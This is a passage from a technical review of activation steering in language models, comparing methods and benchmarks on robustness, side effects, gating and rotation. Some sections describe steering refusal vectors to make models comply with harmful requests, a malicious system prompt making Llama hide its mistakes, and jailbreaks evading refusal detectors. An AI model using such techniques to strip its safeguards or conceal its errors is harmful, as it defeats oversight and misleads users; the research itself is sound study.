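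They also tested strengths from 1 to 20. Most behaviours peaked at a low or moderate strength, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. A few formatting traits benefited from stronger steering. However, the categories ranked differently in this test. Persona archetypes and style cues had the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner as strength increased. Only public figures did badly in both tests. Because the rankings differ, the evidence that personality traits are easier to steer than a pirate persona is weak.

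The steered text was also poor. It averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. The two prompted models, one of which was GPT-4.1, averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. A steered model could therefore score highly for extraversion while largely ignoring the question. The study used the same layer for all 50 behaviours, and another layer might have worked better for some of them.

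### One strength for every situation

A deployed model receives prompts unlike those used to make its steering vector. Tan and colleagues tested how well vectors transfer to different prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Behaviours that responded well to steering with the original prompts usually did so with the changed ones too (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), although the effect was weaker on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback because developers often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

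The same behaviours also tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that success depends mostly on the dataset rather than the model, though later results suggest this conclusion is too strong.

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) used separate calibration data to choose one strength for each method, then kept it fixed. To pass at that strength, a method must control the behaviour on ordinary prompts, preserve general abilities and keep working when the prompt changes. The changes include role-play instructions, new templates, translation and Base64 encoding, which writes data as letters and digits. The benchmark covers six models and eight behaviours, all with multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of hallucination questions on which each of four models chose the target answer with ordinary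 prompts. TopPC is another method based on principal components.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| CAA | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| ITI | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| PCA | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| TopPC | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

CAA raised the share of target answers by 26 percentage points on the smaller Llama model and not at all on the larger one from the same family. PCA and TopPC cut the smaller model's share by more than half. Every value is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests that the test had only 50 questions. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but these gaps are much larger.

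Changing the prompt weakened some of the successes. CAA had raised the smaller Llama model's control score on a second measure, APC, from 0.59 to 0.78. The score fell to 0.67 with a role-play instruction and to 0.72 with a new template. The same changes raised Qwen's score slightly, but steering had achieved little on that model before. These comparisons are between the same steered model under different prompts, so part of the fall could come from the role-play instruction's own effect on the model rather than from weaker steering.

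### Prompts in other languages

SteerScope avoids that problem by comparing the steered and unsteered models in the same language. Yang and colleagues made their vectors and other interventions from English examples, then tested them on matching prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They calculated the gain in the overall score, the same harmonic mean as in AxBench, and took

retention = average gain in the other four languages / gain in English.

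DiffMean, for example, gained 0.219 in English and 0.101 in the other languages, so its retention is 0.101 / 0.219 = 0.46. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts, and the component scores are out of 2.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
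| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

The methods usually still expressed the concept in languages other than English, but they reduced the quality of the text more. DiffMean expressed the concept as strongly as it did in English, but its losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled. Of the 13 methods with a large enough gain to compare, including prompts and fine-tuning, 11 lost more relevance outside English and 9 lost more fluency. A developer who checked only for the concept in Korean would miss this extra loss of quality. The main exception was FLAS, which lost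 more than half of its effect on the concept.

The gap between methods was smaller on Gemma-2-9B, where retention was 0.95 for the prompt, 0.96 for A-PSR and 0.88 for DiffMean. But retention does not measure the size of the effect. On that model, DiffMean gained only 0.30 in the other languages, compared with 1.13 for A-PSR.

### The choice of training examples

A vector also depends on which examples are in its training set. Yang and colleagues measured this by drawing five sets of 24 texts for each concept and training every method on each set. On Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR gained 0.63 on the overall score, with a typical standard deviation of 0.12 between sets. DiffMean gained only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so a developer using DiffMean on this model could easily draw a set that produced no benefit.

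They also varied the number of training texts from 6 to 144. On Gemma-2-9B, HyperSteer and DiffMean kept a relatively large share of their full effect when trained on a few texts, whereas A-PSR, FLAS and ReFT-r1 needed more. A method that needs little data may still be a poor choice. For example, A-PSR trained on 24 texts gained more than four times as much as DiffMean did. More examples can also allow stronger steering. For the vegan persona in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, vectors from small datasets peaked at low strengths, while vectors from larger ones kept improving at higher strengths.

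In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) asked whether the best examples for making a steering vector are those the model saw during fine-tuning. They studied refusal in Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose data is not. From each of seven safety datasets, they made a difference-of-averages vector, using 128 requests with refusals and 128 with helpful answers. They then used the vectors to try to make the models comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. The score is the share of prompts on which at least one tested strength produced the intended change and kept the text readable, averaged over compliance and refusal.

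| Source of the examples | In Tülu's fine-tuning data? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, unused examples | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Scores on Tülu ranged from 0.730 to 0.990 depending on the dataset, but the results do not show that using the model's own training data helps. The three datasets from Tülu's fine-tuning had a higher average than the other four on both models, but their lead was larger on Llama, which is not known to have trained on any of the seven. These three may simply contain better examples of refusal. The closest comparison is between the two halves of CoCoNot, and the half not used to train Tülu did just as well.

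When a model's training data is secret, Bodin and colleagues suggest guessing which examples it contained. They ranked examples by membership scores, which are based largely on the probability the model assigns to each response, and made vectors from the 128 highest-scoring examples of each kind. The table shows the results for one such score, Min-K%++. A prompt counts as lost if steering produced degenerate text at one or more strengths.

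| Examples chosen | Score, Tülu | Prompts lost, Tülu | Score, Llama | Prompts lost, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest membership scores | 0.974 | 2.0% | 0.489 | 40.9% |
| Lowest membership scores | 0.941 | 4.7% | 0.915 | 4.1% |
| Random, average of 10 draws | 0.966 | 2.9% | 0.943 | 3.9% |

Choosing examples by membership score made little difference on Tülu, but on Llama it halved the success rate and increased the share of lost prompts tenfold, though the method, layer, strengths and pool of examples were the same. Examples to which a model assigns especially high probability may resemble each other in ways unrelated to refusal, which would distort the vector. Random selection from a good pool was safer on Llama, where all ten draws scored between 0.929 and 0.965.

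All these scores are upper limits on how well a deployed vector could perform, because the researchers counted a prompt as a success if any strength worked. On Tülu, the typical lowest strength that changed a response ranged from 1 to 5 depending on the benchmark, so one fixed strength would fail on some prompts or steer others more strongly than necessary.

### One vector for four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that changing the strength of a steering vector can change which task a model performs. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a model towards a different one of four tasks at each of four strengths, and not towards the other three. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. The linear representation hypothesis leads us to expect that raising a vector's strength will produce more of the same concept,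 and this result shows that the expectation can fail completely.

In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors to steer towards different tasks, and their sum to steer towards an unrelated third task. Under the hypothesis, the sum should have produced a combination of the first two tasks.

These results show that a vector can work well at one strength without being the direction of a concept. They do not rule out that models store some concepts as directions, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Gradient descent searched specifically for vectors that change their meaning in this way, so the results do not show that ordinary difference-of-averages vectors do the same. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are no more natural than learned vectors, which also tend to steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it precisely.

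Hewitt also concludes that the model processes these directions in a highly non-linear way. That may be right, but simple competition between tasks could produce similar results. For example, later layers might compute a linear score for each of three tasks, and the model might then perform only the task with the highest score.

| Task | Push from first vector | Push from second vector | Push from their sum |
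|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first vector produces task 1, the second produces task 2, and their sum produces task 3, even though the pushes only add up. Competition can also change the outcome as strength rises, as when "carrot" overtook "vegetable" in the three-word example. This explanation works only if the tasks exclude one another, but a response can be negative in sentiment while also doing something else. If the explanation is right, the model could still represent each task as a direction, and the trained vectors would be mixtures of several directions.

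If either explanation is right, testing a vector at one strength does little to predict its effect at another. A developer who lets users adjust steering strength from 0 to 2 should test settings across that range, and test any combination of vectors separately.

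## Limiting the intervention to reduce side effects

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token, so a vector meant to reduce toxic language also disturbs answers about chemistry. Developers can reduce this damage by steering only when needed or by steering fewer tokens. Some methods also keep each activation's length unchanged, on the theory that increasing it harms the text.

### One decision for each prompt

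*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Bruce Lee, Inkit Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which turns steering on or off once per prompt. CAST uses a behaviour vector v, such as one that makes the model refuse, and a condition vector c, which represents the prompts that should trigger steering, such as harmful requests.

1. While the model reads the prompt, compute the cosine of the angle between its activation and c at one early layer.
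2. Compare the cosine with a threshold.
3. If it falls on the triggering side, add αv at the chosen layers for every later token. Otherwise, do nothing.

According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), developers choose CAST's settings by searching the first 15 layers for the layer and threshold that best separate harmful from harmless training prompts. Because CAST checks only the prompt, it can't react if a response turns harmful later.

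The threshold can also fail on harmless prompts. When *AlphaSteer* (2025) tested CAST on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K, accuracy was 0% on every model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most mathematics problems had cosines in the range that triggered refusal. *AlphaSteer* proposes a competing method, and better settings might have avoided this failure, but the CAST paper itself warns that the method is highly sensitive to its settings.

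### A strength for each token and layer

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the yes-or-no decision with a classifier at each steered layer. Their method, DSAS, can be combined with most others. If T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, DSAS uses

h′ = (1 − g)h + g · T(h), where g = sigmoid(θ · h + b).

The classifier outputs g, its estimated probability that the token comes from undesired text. If T adds αv, the formula becomes h′ = h + gαv. With α = 2, a token with g = 0.9 receives 1.8v, and one with g = 0.05 receives 0.1v.

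For toxicity, the researchers trained the classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, because it is often unclear which tokens make a sentence toxic. They then reduced each average to five numbers with PCA, since a classifier with thousands of inputs and 64 examples could separate the two groups by chance. Steering at one layer also affects the classifiers at later ones, so if an early layer has already moved a token away from toxicity, later layers will steer it less.

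The next table compares methods on TET prompts, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text. For each method, the researchers chose the settings that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3% of its original value. Toxicity and MMLU are percentages.

| Method | Toxic, Gemma-2-2B | Perplexity | MMLU | Toxic, Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | MMLU |
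|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 14.8 | 53.1 | 29.4 | 10.7 | 74.2 |
| CAST | 14.1 | 14.8 | 53.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 74.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 6.9 | 15.3 | 52.9 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 72.7 |
| CAA | 4.5 | 15.5 | 51.8 | 14.2 | 11.1 | 73.1 |
| CAA with DSAS | 3.5 | 14.8 | 51.8 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 73.0 |
| ITI | 7.0 | 15.0 | 52.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 | 72.7 |
| ITI with DSAS | 3.2 | 14.9 | 51.5 | 13.8 | 11.1 | 72.7 |
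| LinEAS | 6.5 | 14.8 | 52.0 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 73.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 2.3 | 15.5 | 51.6 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 73.8 |

The limits keep perplexity and MMLU similar for all methods, so the benefit of DSAS appears as lower toxicity. DSAS reduced toxicity for all three steering methods on both models and on a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. CAST did well on Qwen2.5-7B but had little effect on Gemma.

Because Wikipedia text and MMLU questions are harmless, these scores don't show how well the model writes when g is high. An experiment in steering a model away from bananas suggests that it can write poorly. For a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, CAA with DSAS avoided bananas but wrote "He lives in the file", followed by more nonsense. DSAS did protect an unrelated story about an old man in a forest, which continued with an old man "who had many children", whereas CAA alone produced programming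 text.

The researchers also trained the classifiers and the LinEAS maps together, with a penalty for changing harmless text. Without the penalty, the classifiers learned to output nearly 1 for everything. Joint training reduced toxicity on Gemma to as little as 0.9%, but it did not beat separately trained classifiers on either Qwen model.

### Moving only the tokens below a threshold

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* introduces two rules that leave some tokens unsteered. In its main tests, a malicious system prompt instructed Llama-3.3-70B to hide its mistakes or be cold towards distressed users, and the goal of steering was to restore honesty or compassion.

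For honesty, the researchers trained a classifier on activations from honest and dishonest responses. It gave them a direction v of length 1 and a threshold m. Each token has a position ρ = h · v along that direction. If ρ is at least m, neither rule changes the token. Otherwise, the rules are

Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP): h′ = h + (s − ρ)v, where s = μ + ασ

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP): h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v.

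Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest examples along v. StTP moves every token below the threshold to the same target s. At α = 1, StMP moves a token to the same distance on the other side of the threshold.

The study's preferred strengths for honesty were 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP. If m = 0, μ = 1 and σ = 0.25, the StTP target is 1 + 36 × 0.25 = 10.

| Position before steering | After StTP | After StMP |
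|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 10 | 7 |

StTP moves every token below the threshold all the way to the target, so a token just below the threshold moves by 10.1. Under StMP, the same token moves by only 0.8. This difference probably explains their different effects on MMLU, because in Llama, tokens from ordinary questions lay near or below the honesty threshold even though they needed no correction. The table gives honesty and compassion scores out of 100, and MMLU accuracy as a percentage.

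| Method | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | About 69 | 78 | About 75 |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Under honesty steering, StTP lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, more than the fixed vector, which steered every token. A badly placed threshold can therefore lower accuracy more than having no threshold. On Qwen3.6-27B, StTP changed the score by only about 0.6 points, so the problem seems to be where the threshold fell in Llama rather than the rule itself.

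StMP lost only about 3 points on Llama, but it also restored less honesty, so some of its advantage may come from weaker steering. A test in which a system prompt made Llama abusive gives better evidence for both rules. StTP and StMP scored 83.1 and 79.0 on non-toxicity, almost as high as the fixed vector's 85.0. Their AlpacaEval win rates against the unsteered model stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength, while the fixed vector's fell to 6% at the strength that gave its score of 85.0.

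The rules also reduced repetition in long conversations. Under compassion steering with the fixed vector, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns. It rose less with StTP and stayed stable with StMP.

### Skipping tokens at random

*A Coin Flip Per Token* reduces the number of steered tokens without a classifier. For each token, the method draws a value k, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and applies

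h′ = h + kαv.

The first version steers each token with probability p, so at p = 0.5 it steers about half the tokens. The second makes one random draw per text and steers either all of the first 32 or 64 tokens or none. The researchers used SAE features to steer Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B away from toxicity and towards fear or sadness. The last two columns of the Gemma results below show the fall in the toxicity score and the rise in the fear score, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

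| Method | p | Share of tokens steered | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.1 | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Each token separately | 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Each token separately | 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Each token separately | 0.7 | 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| Each token separately | 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 32 tokens | 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
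| First 64 tokens | 0.9 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

Steering 49% of tokens kept 90% of the toxicity reduction achieved by steering 87%, but only 43% of the increase in fear. More of the effect remained in Llama, where steering half the tokens preserved over 95% of the full toxicity reduction and steering 70% preserved over three quarters of the effect on emotions. These results fit Dixon and colleagues' view that suppressing a concept requires a smaller change than inducing one.

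For toxicity reduction on Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens. But the researchers used the same steering strength α throughout, so steering fewer tokens also meant less steering overall. They found that the effect of steering levels off at high α, so a lower α at every token might also have improved fluency while keeping most of the effect. To show that skipping tokens is better than steering every token more weakly, a study would need to compare the fluency of both methods at the same reduction in toxicity.

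The effect of steering depends on which tokens are steered as well as how many. In the honesty study, steering only the response gave honesty scores of 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 for steering both the prompt and the response. Leaving the prompt unsteered improved coherence by only about two points.

Steering only the first token of a response can also fail. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, tried this to make Mistral 7B answer in Italian. The model began with "Due", the Italian for "two", and then continued in English with "to the arid climate". Their own method sets a new strength at each step i:

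αᵢ = min(KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ), 2).

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of the most likely next tokens without steering and with steering at a strength of 2. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ. Once the answer is in Italian, the unsteered model will probably continue in Italian anyway, so the difference is small and the strength falls. In most tests that combined a language with informality or unsafe content, this method gave the best balance between control and fluency, but it requires calculating the model's predictions twice for each token.

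### Restoring length and clamping

*A Coin Flip Per Token* also uses two corrections to limit how far steering moves an activation. Norm restoration returns the activation to its original length:

h″ = h′ × (length of h) / (length of h′).

Clamping keeps the activation's position along v within a range, which was 0 to 40 in the experiments. If the position is 55, clamping subtracts 15v. If clamping follows norm restoration, the order in which the paper presents them, it changes the activation's length again.

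In a test on Gemma, norm restoration, clamping and a repetition penalty, applied together, reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two thirds. The penalty reduces repetition directly by making words that have already appeared less likely. The researchers attribute the improvement to keeping activations close to their natural range and say that steering was no weaker. This explanation is incomplete, because clamping weakens steering whenever it takes effect. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norm restoration alone made little difference to ordinary steering, so clamping and the penalty may account for most of the improvement.

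### Rotating activations

Rotation methods are designed to keep the length unchanged from the start. *Angular Steering* chooses a plane related to the target behaviour, such as refusal. If an activation has coordinates x and y in that plane, rotating it by an angle φ gives

x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ.

Angular Steering rotates part of the activation and leaves the rest unchanged. Rotation preserves length. For example, rotating (3, 4) by 90° gives (−4, 3), and both have a length of 5. The angle replaces the steering coefficient α, which developers may have to adjust from layer to layer because activations tend to grow longer in later layers. An adaptive variant in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) rotates only activations that already point partly towards the target feature. *Selective Steering* (2026) argues that the efficient implementation of Angular Steering does not preserve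 length, even when the angle is zero.

Spherical Steering, a method from 2026, combines rotation with a condition. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), it compares the activation with the CAA direction μ, scaled to length 1, and with the opposite direction, −μ. If the activation sufficiently favours −μ, the method rotates it towards μ. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) identifies the rotation as spherical linear interpolation, for which the standard formula is

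u′ = [sin((1 − α)ω) u + sin(αω) μ] / sin ω,

where u is the activation scaled to length 1 and ω is the angle between u and μ. Multiplying u′ by the original length gives the steered activation. Suppose μ = (1, 0) and the activation is (−5, 8.66), which has length 10 and lies at 120° to μ. At α = 0.25, it turns by a quarter of that angle, or 30°, and becomes (0, 10). It no longer points away from μ, and its length is still 10.

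In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), steering for refusal with a spherical update, which rotates activations, defended models against harmful prompts more successfully than a matched additive update. Both updates largely preserved the activations of harmless prompts.

Aparin and Gaintseva show, however, that addition produces the same activation as Spherical Steering if the developer chooses α for each token to reach the same angle and then restores the activation's original length. Spherical Steering's advantage over ordinary addition may therefore come mainly from adjusting the change for each token. Length may matter less because transformers usually rescale an activation before a layer processes it.

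Spherical Steering did poorly in SteerScope, where Yang and colleagues tested it at 14 strengths. In the language-transfer test on Gemma-2-2B, it did not reach the 0.1 gain in overall score required for the main comparison. DiffMean, which also calculates its direction without training, gained 0.219.

Spherical Steering may not suit the concepts in SteerScope, because it steers only activations that point towards the opposite of the target concept. Refusing and complying are opposites, but a text about trains is not the opposite of a text about carrots, so the rule may skip tokens that need steering to introduce the concept.

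### Problems that remain

A method that steers only when needed depends on how accurately it detects harmful requests. Harmful requests with jailbreaks can produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so a detector that catches more jailbreaks may also react to more harmless requests. Because most requests are harmless, even a small error rate can lead the method to steer more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and the detector catches 90% of them but also reacts to 5% of harmless requests, the method will steer 9 harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones.

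Even with a perfect detector, a vector that carries other concepts would shift them in the text it steers. If r is the direction of an unrelated concept, reducing the gate value g shrinks the intended and unintended shifts by the same proportion. With v = (2, −1, 0) and r = (0, 1, 0), halving gα from 1 to 0.5 changes the intended shift gα(v · v) from 5 to 2.5 and the unintended shift gα(v · r) from −1 to −0.5. Skipping tokens at random has the same limitation, because each steered token receives the same mixture. These methods can still protect text that needs no steering.

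Limiting steering is harder for writing style, because style usually applies to the whole response. A detector for formal-prose requests would switch steering on for the entire answer, so it would not reduce side effects within that answer. Scalena and colleagues found that even weak steering towards formality or informality raised perplexity considerably when the strength was constant or declined on a fixed schedule. Their adaptive method may help with a register such as informality, because a model tends to continue informally once the text is informal. Sentence rhythm and organisation may need control throughout a text, and none of these experiments tested an author's style. For imitating an author, PSR's gate, a separate strength for each text, or a prompt combined with weaker steering may be more useful than a detector that only decides when to steer.
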